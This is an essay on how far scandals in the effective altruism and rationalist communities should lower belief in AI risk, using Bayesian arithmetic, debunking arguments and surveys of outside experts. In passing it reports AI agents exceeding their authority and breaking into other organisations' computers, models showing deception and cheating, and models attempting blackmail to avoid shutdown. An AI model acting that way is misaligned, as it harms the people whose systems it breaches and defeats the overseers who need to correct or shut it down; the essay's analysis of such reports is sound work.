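The source of a claim matters more when listeners have to take the speaker's word for it. The *Genetic Fallacy* page on Fallacy Files distinguishes testimony from argument. A liar's testimony deserves little credit, but a liar can still offer a good argument, because listeners can check the reasoning. If Bankman-Fried had written an essay arguing that a very capable AI would resist being switched off, his fraud would have no bearing on whether the argument worked. But if he had claimed to have seen this happen in a secret experiment, his conviction would be a strong reason to doubt him.

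Rationalists accept this point. *The Genetic Fallacy*, a post on LessWrong, gives the example of trusting a move suggested by the chess computer Deep Blue. People can't examine every position it considered, so they rely on what they know about its program. If they learned that the program had a serious bug, they would be right to trust the move less, although it might still be a good one.

Who paid for a piece of research can matter in the same way. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of this gap may be innocent, because companies may prefer to pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work. But a patient who knows only that a report praises a drug should be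 less impressed if the manufacturer paid for the report.

Most writing about AI risk mixes argument with testimony. Anyone can examine the argument that a machine with a goal will try to protect itself. But readers usually have to trust researchers about what a model did in an experiment, and how often, unless the researchers publish enough for others to repeat the work. So even readers who check the arguments carefully depend to some extent on the community's honesty and competence.

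### Debunking a belief

Critics who say that people only fear AI because of the company they keep are making a debunking argument. *When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”*, a paper on how people respond to such explanations, sets out the usual form:

1. A process that doesn't track the truth explains our belief, so we would hold the belief whether or not it was true.
2. If we learn that we would hold a belief whether or not it was true, we should abandon it.
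3. So we should abandon the belief.

Its example is a person who thinks sunlight is extremely dangerous and then learns that she has caught a virus that causes that belief. She should stop relying on her conviction, but she hasn't learned that sunlight is safe, so throwing away her sun cream would be a new mistake. She should go back to whatever she had reason to think before she fell ill, and then look up the evidence on skin cancer.

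The first premise is hard to establish for AI risk, because a belief can have a cause that is also a good reason for it. *You just believe that because* (White 2010) gives the example of believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because you remember that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both causes the belief and justifies it. Similarly, someone might fear AI only because she read Yudkowsky's essays, and her fear would be justified if the essays contain good reasons. The charge that she believes it only because her friends do is more damaging, but her friends may have had good reasons too.

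Sometimes the best explanation of why people hold a belief is that it is true. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, describes inferring a belief's truth on these grounds as a legitimate way to reason from its origin. If a whole village thinks that a certain dog bites, the dog has probably bitten somebody. Klement adds that a rival account of the belief's origin can refute such an argument. If a neighbour with a grudge invented the story, the village's opinion is no longer much evidence that the dog bites.

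Many people notice that hundreds of well-informed people are worried about AI, and infer that those people have seen a danger. Critics say the worry spread because these people recruited, paid and befriended one another. Scandals matter to this dispute if they make the critics' explanation more likely.

How much support a person's belief loses when the rival account becomes more plausible depends on how she relied on the network. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, distinguishes treating an expert as an authority, whose word replaces one's own reasons, from treating the expert as an adviser, whose advice one weighs with everything else one knows. Lackey argues against the authority model partly because it would make the beliefs of cult members rational. A member who asks whether to trust the group answers with ideas the group gave her, so "the more insular a community is,"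 the more easily its beliefs survive her reflection.

Someone who treated the AI safety network as an authority has no other basis for judging AI risk once she stops trusting it, and may go from alarm to contempt. If she had treated it as an adviser, she would only need to give its advice less weight.

### Counting heads

Suppose a hundred safety researchers all say that AI is dangerous. How much more should this impress us than one researcher saying so?

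Goldman answers with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. His calculation uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Let *H* be the claim, and let *X* and *Y* be two people who believe it. The ratio for both beliefs together is

[P(*X* believes *H* | *H*) ÷ P(*X* believes *H* | not-*H*)] × [P(*Y* believes *H* | *X* does, *H*) ÷ P(*Y* believes *H* | *X* does, not-*H*)].

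The vertical bar means "given that". If *Y* copies *X* blindly, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, so the bracket equals 1 and *Y* adds no evidence. The bracket also equals 1 if *Y* follows *X* only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as he is equally likely to follow whether *H* is true or false.

If a listener gives a claim a 10% probability and *X*'s opinion has a likelihood ratio of 3, she should move to 25%. An equally good and fully independent opinion from *Y* would take her to 50%, but if *Y* only copied *X*, she should stay at 25%. According to Goldman, *Y*'s opinion adds something only if he might have noticed when *X* was wrong. He could do this by reaching his view separately, for example through his own experiment, or by checking *X*'s reasons carefully for faults.

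Other philosophers think Goldman discounts followers too heavily. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that the principle isn't true in general and that its formal proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Lackey separates people who rely on others thoughtfully from those who merely parrot them. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, gives the example of a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. His copying is some evidence that Beth is good at logic if he first made sure that she was, but no evidence if he would have copied anybody.

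This objection helps the AI safety network. If a policy researcher trusts an engineer about AI because that engineer has often been right, the researcher's agreement adds a little evidence beyond the engineer's opinion. A newcomer who repeats what everyone at the office says adds none.

Barnett also shows that large numbers can mislead even when nobody copies. Suppose there are two ways of telling a chicken's sex by looking at it, each correct 90% of the time. Dawn watches how a chicken moves its head and judges it female. Millions of people watch how the same chicken struts and judge it male. Everyone has applied their method perfectly, but an onlooker should think the chicken is about equally likely to be female or male, because the millions all used the same method. In Barnett's view, an opinion counts only to the extent that we could not have predicted it from the opinions we already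 knew.

Many people came to AI risk through the same few essays and books. Even if they all read carefully and thought for themselves, they may share any mistake in how those works frame the problem. An honest person who rechecks the argument in the same terms will probably make the same mistake.

Choosing people for their opinions creates a similar problem. Nguyen (2018), in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, imagines a fan of the Paleo diet who assembles a group of advisers because they also favour it. Their agreement gives him very little evidence for the diet, even if each adviser reached that view alone, because he chose them for holding it. Hiring for AI safety unintentionally has a similar effect, since people who think the risk is negligible seldom apply.

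Nguyen distinguishes an epistemic bubble, whose members don't hear from outsiders, from an echo chamber, whose members have learned to distrust them. New information can burst a bubble, but members of an echo chamber may take it as further proof that outsiders are dishonest. Brent Dill's followers at Black Lotus were in something close to an echo chamber, because he taught them to look for a selfish motive behind anyone outsiders respected. The wider AI safety network looks more like a bubble. Its researchers rarely engage with AI ethics papers, but its donors have paid critics to argue against their views.

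Statisticians have a formula for how many independent opinions a group is worth. Suppose *n* people each make an estimate, their random errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of *r*. If σ² is the variance of one person's error, the variance of the group's average is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* fully independent people would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

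*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With 100 researchers and an error correlation of *r* = 0.2, the equivalent number of independent researchers is 100 ÷ 20.8, or about 4.8. Adding another 900 like them would raise the figure only to 4.98, because it cannot exceed 1/*r*, which is 5 here. Five people whose errors were unrelated to the network's or to one another's would add about as much information as the original hundred.

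Nobody has measured *r* for the AI safety network, and the result depends heavily on it. If *r* were 0.05, the hundred people would count as about 17 independent ones, and if it were 0.5, they would count as two. A scandal can matter by revealing that people rely on one another more than outsiders thought. The formula also covers only random errors. If the field attracts people who were already worried, that bias affects all hundred estimates, and averaging doesn't remove it.

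Greater variety might reduce both problems. *Value of Independence Between Experts* argues that groups with a wider range of critical viewpoints are less likely to accept a mistaken hypothesis, though it concedes that a purely formal proof isn't possible. Dellsén thinks experts should think for themselves partly because this makes an expert consensus safer for everyone else to rely on. If so, a safety researcher who reports her own estimate is more useful to the public than one who adjusts it to match a respected colleague's.

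### A scandal in numbers

We can now roughly calculate how much a scandal should change someone's beliefs. The numbers below are invented, but the calculation shows which of them matter.

A reader has studied the arguments and thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is dangerous enough to need action now (the risk claim). She also thinks there is a 30% chance that the network of people who worry about AI is unreliable. A reliable network would endorse the claim with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false. An unreliable network would endorse it with probability 0.8 either way, because its members repeat one another.

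She then learns that the network endorses the claim. If she were certain the network was reliable, she would move to 25%, because the endorsement would be three times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. If she were certain it was unreliable, she would stay at 10%. Her actual answer should be between the two.

To find the chance that the claim is true, she needs to know how the endorsement affects her opinion of the network. Taking true and false claims together, a reliable network would endorse a claim like this 36% of the time (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3), and an unreliable one 80% of the time. Weighting these by her starting estimates gives 0.7 × 0.36 = 0.252 for a reliable network and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for an unreliable one. The chance that the network is unreliable therefore rises from 30% to 49%, since endorsing a claim she finds improbable should lower her opinion of the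 endorsers. The chance that the claim is true becomes 0.51 × 25% + 0.49 × 10% = 17.7%.

After a scandal breaks, she multiplies 0.24 by 1.5 if such scandals are 1.5 times as likely in unreliable networks as in reliable ones, or by nine if they are nine times as likely. She then repeats the last step.

| What the reader knows | Chance the network is unreliable | Chance the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
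| Only the arguments | 30% | 10% |
| The network endorses the claim | 49% | 17.7% |
| The endorsement and a scandal 1.5 times likelier in an unreliable network | 59% | 16.2% |
| The endorsement and a scandal nine times likelier in an unreliable network | 90% | 11.6% |

The ordinary scandal lowers the reader's probability for the claim by 1.5 percentage points. Even the very damaging one doesn't lower it below 10%, because she loses only the support she drew from the network's testimony.

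The 10% floor depends on the assumption that an unreliable network endorses true and false claims equally often. If it instead endorsed true claims with probability 0.6 and false ones with probability 0.8, its support would count against a claim, and the very damaging scandal would lower the reader's probability to 9.5%.

To show that the network is worse than a coin toss at identifying real problems, a critic would need a record of its false alarms, and misconduct doesn't provide one. The claim isn't absurd, since effective altruists look for problems that others neglect, and people neglect some problems because they aren't real.

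The floor also depends on the reader having reached 10% without the network's help. Suppose its members chose the essays she read, and she would have said 4% had she read the critics as thoroughly. Losing all trust in the network should then move her towards 4%.

The calculation assumes that the scandal is evidence about the claim only through what it shows about the network's reliability. Suppose a leak showed that safety researchers had hidden a large experiment in which AI models behaved well. She would learn about AI as well as about the researchers, and what she learned about AI could lower her confidence in the claim to well below her starting point. None of the scandals around EA and the rationalists has been of this kind.

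Several scandals are stronger evidence against a belief than one, but perhaps not by much. Four independent scandals, each 1.5 times as likely in an unreliable network as in a reliable one, have a combined likelihood ratio of about 5 and would lower the claim's probability to 12.6%. But if several happened because friends were judging friends, the later ones add little to the evidence from the first, just as the guru's followers add little to the guru's own testimony.

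A scandal also tells a reader very little new if she already distrusted the network. If she believed there was an 80% chance that it was unreliable, its endorsement would have raised her probability for the claim only from 10% to 11.5%, and the worst scandal would lower it to 10.2%.

Critics and defenders can therefore agree on the arithmetic and still disagree about whether the right figure for a given episode is closer to 1.5 or 9. The rates of misconduct in comparable communities are too uncertain to settle this. Two scandals in science are helpful here because people later checked whether the findings held up.

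### The climate emails and the Stapel affair

In November 2009, shortly before a United Nations climate summit, somebody hacked a server at the University of East Anglia and released more than a thousand emails from its Climatic Research Unit. The unit compiled one of the main records of global temperature. In one email, the unit's director described using a "trick" to "hide the decline". In others, he discussed deleting correspondence and keeping papers he thought were bad out of a major international report.

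The phrase "hide the decline" sounded worse than it was. The decline was in temperatures that researchers had inferred from certain tree rings, which stopped matching thermometer readings after about 1960. Nobody was hiding a fall in actual temperatures. But the graph gave readers no clear sign of this mismatch, and one of the later inquiries called it misleading.

Inquiries in Britain and the United States criticised the unit for being secretive and handling requests for data poorly, but did not overturn its scientific findings. The most useful inquiry, led by the former civil servant Muir Russell, checked the unit's warming trend independently. His team downloaded publicly available temperature data, wrote its own program in a couple of days and got much the same result. American agencies had also published similar records.

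The Climategate emails were about how scientists handled data and peer review, which are part of the procedure that produced the belief. It was therefore reasonable for a member of the public to trust climate science a little less in December 2009. Once other people had repeated the procedure and got the same answer, the emails were no longer a reason to doubt the temperature record.

The Stapel affair turned out worse for its field. Diederik Stapel was a well-known social psychologist at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. In 2011 junior researchers reported that his results looked suspicious, and he admitted that he had invented data for years. Committees from three universities where he had worked found fraud in more than 50 of his publications.

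The fraud was weak evidence about other psychologists, since inventing data is rare and most of them were presumably honest. But the committees asked why nobody had noticed for so long. In their 2012 final report, they blamed wider research habits. Researchers repeated an experiment until it worked and published only the successful version, or left out the parts that hadn't worked, and reviewers sometimes encouraged this. The committees had looked only at work connected with Stapel, so they couldn't know how common these habits were.

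A large group of psychologists tested this more directly in 2015 by repeating 100 studies from three leading journals. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a statistically significant result, meaning one that chance alone would seldom produce, but only 36% of the repeat studies did. A failed repeat doesn't prove that the original finding was false, because the new study may have differed in some important way or been too small. Even so, a gap that large is hard to explain unless the published results were much less reliable than they appeared.

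Both scandals showed outsiders where to look, and in both cases outsiders learned far more from the later checks than from the scandal itself. The Stapel affair was more damaging because the inquiry uncovered a way of working that many honest researchers shared. This suggests judging the scandals around AI safety by whether they exposed the procedure that produced the belief.

### Applying the test

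| Type of episode | What it exposed | Did this help to produce AI risk beliefs? | Effect on the network's word about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud by a major donor | How leaders judged a friend who gave them money | Hardly, though both involve trust in insiders | Small |
| Harmful psychology at Leverage Research | How an isolated group came to accept untested theories of the mind | No | Very small |
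| Secrecy around MIRI | Pressure not to publish doubts about when powerful AI would arrive | Yes, in one circle and for a few years, if Jessica Taylor is right | Considerable for that circle's dates, small for the rest |
| Killings linked to the Zizians | What can happen when isolated people act on long chains of reasoning | Only in that many rationalists admire such reasoning | Very small |
| Mishandled misconduct complaints | How friends and colleagues judged people they valued | Only where people treated an accusation as a threat to AI safety | Small, but larger if accusers or doubters lost work for that reason |
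| The Nonlinear dispute | How readily readers believed a one-sided inquiry by someone they trusted | Possibly, since people may accept claims about AI in the same way | Small |

The FTX Future Fund paid for work on AI risk, but funding an experiment with stolen money doesn't make its results wrong, just as Hitler's donation to research on the harms of tobacco didn't make tobacco safe.

The MIRI episode comes closest to being evidence against a belief. If Taylor is right, then for a time the circle agreed about dates partly because of pressure, and an outsider should give that agreement little weight.

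The UK AI Security Institute's review of the scheming studies exposed more of the procedure, and no scandal prompted it. The faults it found resemble the ordinary research habits that the Stapel committees criticized.

One objection is that the test is too narrow, because a scandal may reveal a general trait, such as vanity or a dislike of bad news, that would affect everything a group does. This is a fair reason to choose a ratio somewhat above one, but the evidence is indirect. A doctor who cheats on her taxes may also be careless with her patients, but her prescriptions would be better evidence of that than her tax return.

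Most readers won't inspect the research. Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best evidence available to them, because some questions that only experts can answer in advance become easy for everyone to answer later. For example, only an astronomer can say today whether a particular town will see an eclipse on a given day in 2130, but anyone in the town will be able to check when that day comes.

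Readers can also check forecasts about AI once their dates pass, including the 2017 prediction of human-level AI that Taylor described. Nobody can usefully score a forecast of human extinction afterwards. But the people who make such forecasts also predict what the next generation of models will be able to do, and readers can check those predictions within a year or two.

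## Who holds the risk beliefs outside the network

Anyone who no longer trusts the network can still look for people who came to fear AI independently. If a computer scientist with no ties to effective altruism or LessWrong has examined the evidence and thinks AI is dangerous, Bankman-Fried's fraud is no reason to doubt her.

Whether people outside the network hold the risk beliefs depends on which belief we mean. Some people think only that AI systems sometimes act against their instructions. Others also think that AI could cause a catastrophe, and some of those think human extinction is likely or near. Outside support varies widely across these beliefs.

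### AI systems that act against instructions

AI companies admitted in 2026 that their own agents had exceeded their authority and broken into other organisations' computers. People can believe these admissions without trusting the network, because a company gains little by confessing to a break-in.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the International AI Safety Report, a yearly review of the evidence. When the 2026 edition came out, he said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Since the previous edition, some leading models had shown early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness, which means recognising their own circumstances, such as being tested.

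People who accept all this still disagree about what it means. An agent may break a rule just because doing so gets it a higher score. Some of the agents that broke into real systems were taking hacking tests at the time, so they had been told to attack something and attacked the wrong target. Their makers' failure to contain them is worrying, but it doesn't show that the agents had any larger aim.

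### The chance of a catastrophe

The best recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In May and June 2026, the institute surveyed three groups it questions regularly: AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have an excellent record of predicting events. It asked how likely AI was to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

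Fifty deaths is a low bar, since a single plane crash can kill more. The institute also asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert's answer depended heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
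| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Someone who gives the rapid scenario a 20% chance and the slow one 80%, ignoring everything in between, would estimate a 3.6% chance of catastrophe by 2100. Much of the disagreement about catastrophe is therefore about speed.

Another group of experts sounds far more alarmed. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late-2025 study of 272 experts. They thought that if the world carries on as usual, 18 of 24 AI risks each have a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

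The two sets of answers are hard to reconcile. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a one-in-four chance that the smaller event, if it happens, will happen by 2031. Multiplying that by the 62% chance that it happens at all gives roughly 15%. But if 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, at least one would occur 85% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁸). The risks in the larger study surely overlap, and its participants may have counted losses that build up over years, as they might from misinformation. It was also a Delphi study, in which people answer the same questions over several rounds and see the group's answers in between. This lets them correct mistakes, but it makes their final answers less independent than their first ones.

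Many researchers outside the network worry more about what people will do with AI than about AI itself. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and probably the best-known sceptic of an AI takeover, calls "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger. He could be right to doubt a takeover and still expect AI to do enormous harm. The website Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% found it highly plausible that a self-improving AI would become a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% found it somewhat plausible, and only 8% ruled it out.

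### Whether extinction is likely or near

The most cited survey on extinction risk from AI comes from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It collected its latest answers in December 2024 and released them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in the survey a year earlier. A quarter of the researchers put the chance at 25% or more.

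Aaron Scher, a researcher at MIRI, described this result to TVW as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". His description is stronger than what the researchers said, because someone who imagined people surviving under the control of machines could have given the same answer. The main question also didn't specify a time frame.

The researchers expressed less alarm in their other answers. Asked about the next thirty years, 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, but only 46% had that much concern about a powerful AI with the wrong goals. As many wanted AI to develop faster (34%) as wanted it to slow down. Perhaps they think the worst outcomes are far off, or that slowing down wouldn't help. Some may also have written "10%" without meaning it as a number they would act on. In a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers,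 which Portfolio also describes, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern.

The researchers' forecast dates are no more stable. The median researcher expected an even chance by 2042 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, compared with 2061 in the first survey. When the question was about automating every occupation, the median date was 2098. A machine that can do every task could presumably do every job, so the wording of the question seems to explain much of the 56-year gap.

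Researchers elsewhere are just as divided. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance that AI will cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, said 60–80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and still others said nobody knows enough to give a number.

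*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes an earlier survey, from 2023, in which between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. But in a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters put the risk of extinction far below the specialists' estimate. Since superforecasters now give a smaller AI disaster a slightly higher probability than the experts do, general complacency about AI probably doesn't explain their low estimates of extinction.

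The people who say publicly that extinction may be near are mostly insiders. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic and used to work at MIRI, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, another longtime safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Both may be right, but they formed their views inside the network.

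### Who answers the surveys

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, acknowledges that her team has ties to the AI safety community. In the latest round, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses, and about a tenth of the recipients replied. Critics suspect that people worried about AI were more likely to reply.

Grace's defence, which uses the 2023 figures, is fairly strong. The team wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at six leading venues, paid people to take part and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered one question reached the end, so few people can have quit because the extinction questions annoyed them. Only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them gave high estimates, excluding their answers would lower the median only to about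 the original 45th percentile. The mean would move more, because a few very high answers can raise it a lot.

She found that the median for people who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little" was 5%, the same as for everyone.

This is good evidence that the network didn't produce the number by filling the survey with its own members, but poor evidence that the number is right. A researcher who can't remember ever thinking about smarter-than-human machines is independent of the network, but she has no evidence of her own either. Her 5% may just mean "small, but I can't rule it out". Grace treats the forecasts as rough estimates. She thinks their main use is to disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, and they do disprove it.

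An audience that chose to attend an event on AI risk gave very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event had a median estimate of existential risk from AI of about 50% before it began. The paper compares this with 5% among AI researchers in 2023 and attributes the gap mainly to differences between the two groups, though the question wording also differed slightly and AI had improved in the meantime.

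Selection can also make a sample too optimistic. People rarely spend a career on a technology they think is useless or immoral, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many optimistic researchers. In a 2025 Pew survey, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to be good for the United States over the next twenty years. A 10% risk estimate from a mostly optimistic group is harder to dismiss than the same figure from AI's critics.

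Public opinion is no better as independent evidence. In a Politico poll of about 2,100 American adults, reported by Kommersant, 63% saw a real risk that AI will destroy humanity. The pollsters asked them in mid-September 2026, just after a week of headlines about that risk. A few months earlier, the public had put the chance of an AI disaster that kills 50 people at 35%.

### Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors

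Geoffrey Hinton is the best example of someone outside the network who takes these risks seriously. He won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, and was famous long before effective altruism existed. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) reports that he gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within twenty years. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain*. The two figures fit together well, because a 10% risk in each of two decades gives a 19% risk over twenty years (1 − 0.9²). His estimate hardly changed in a year of rapid progress, though the 2026 figure was for a worse outcome.

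Bengio and Hinton give reasons that anyone can examine. Bengio says capabilities arrived much sooner than he expected. The International Business Times reports that he used to think powerful AI was decades or even centuries off, and now thinks it could be only a few years away. He could see this progress in the systems themselves, without reading Yudkowsky. His reason bears more on how soon powerful AI could arrive than on whether it would kill anyone.

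Hinton's reasons in 2025 were less independent. He pointed to models that had tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. Blackmail scenarios are among the experiments that Summerfield's team criticised as loaded. A scientist with no ties to the network can still rely on its experiments, and if those are flawed, his opinion is less well supported.

Bengio, Hinton and LeCun pioneered the same technology, but LeCun, unlike the other two, thinks fears of AI takeover are overblown. A reader therefore can't settle the question by trusting the pioneers.

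*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) has 22 authors, including Hinton and Bengio. Some have no obvious stake in the network, such as Andrew Barto of the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Others work for OpenAI or Anthropic, or for GovAI or Forethought, two research groups close to effective altruism, so the paper can't count as 22 independent opinions.

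Their argument matters more than their number, because others can check it. Suppose AI systems do all the research at an AI company. Each improvement gives the company more or better artificial researchers, but also makes the next improvement harder to find. The paper measures the balance between these two effects with a quantity called *r*. Progress slows if *r* is below 1, continues at the same pace if *r* is exactly 1, and accelerates if *r* is above 1. Historical data from three areas of AI research gave central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half.

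A lack of computing power may well get in the way too, since new ideas need testing. Chan and colleagues concede that if experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone couldn't set off such an explosion. Nobody outside the companies knows whether experiments need proportionally more. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, found no agreement on whether progress is more likely to speed up or level off. It warns that new data may not settle the question, since the two sides make different assumptions about how AI research works.

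The paper gives strong support from outside the network to the belief that AI could cause a catastrophe. It gives much weaker support to the belief that AI could cause extinction, because it mentions extinction only as the most extreme of several outcomes of losing control and doesn't estimate its probability.

### What companies gain from the alarm

An AI company that warns its product is dangerously powerful also advertises the product's power, which may please investors. Some sceptics add that rules written out of fear of an AI catastrophe could help the largest companies, which can afford to follow them, and hurt smaller competitors.

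Jacob Coxon, who spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Leaving a well-paid job makes him more credible on that point, but his colleagues' sincerity doesn't make them right. Anthropic also already had many people from the AI safety world long before he left.

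Palisade Research, a nonprofit that warns about AI, released interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more and called that absurdly high. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, drew disproportionately from safety teams, and admits that the group isn't representative. When discussing marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

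Commercial interest affects a company's credibility differently on each of the three beliefs. Talk of superhuman machines may help a company raise money, so its forecasts deserve some suspicion. Admitting that its own agents broke into somebody's servers invites lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, so the company is most credible on the modest claim that AI systems act against instructions.

### Do the arguments persuade, or select?

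A 2025 survey of AI experts found that those least worried about extinction tended to be the least familiar with AI safety arguments.

Safety researchers can read this as good news. Perhaps many sceptics have never encountered the case for AI risk and would worry more if they did. On this reading, polls of AI researchers understate the danger because most respondents haven't studied it. Knowing how to build a model doesn't make someone an expert on what happens when a much more capable one pursues the wrong goal.

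Critics can interpret the same correlation as another effect of who chooses to join the network. People who already feel uneasy about AI are more likely to look up the arguments, and most of what they find comes from the network. People who consider the idea silly won't learn its vocabulary, just as most people who reject astrology can't explain what a rising sign is. Familiarity would then measure contact with the network.

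Both things probably happen, and interviews can't easily separate them either, particularly when the interviewers come from the same circle. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, which lists MATS, the safety training programme, as an affiliation.

A better test would start with researchers who haven't volunteered to discuss AI risk. A random half would read the best case for worrying about it and the best objections, and the rest would read about something else. If the first group became more worried than the second, the arguments would have persuaded them. If not, the link between knowledge and worry would mostly reflect who seeks out the arguments.
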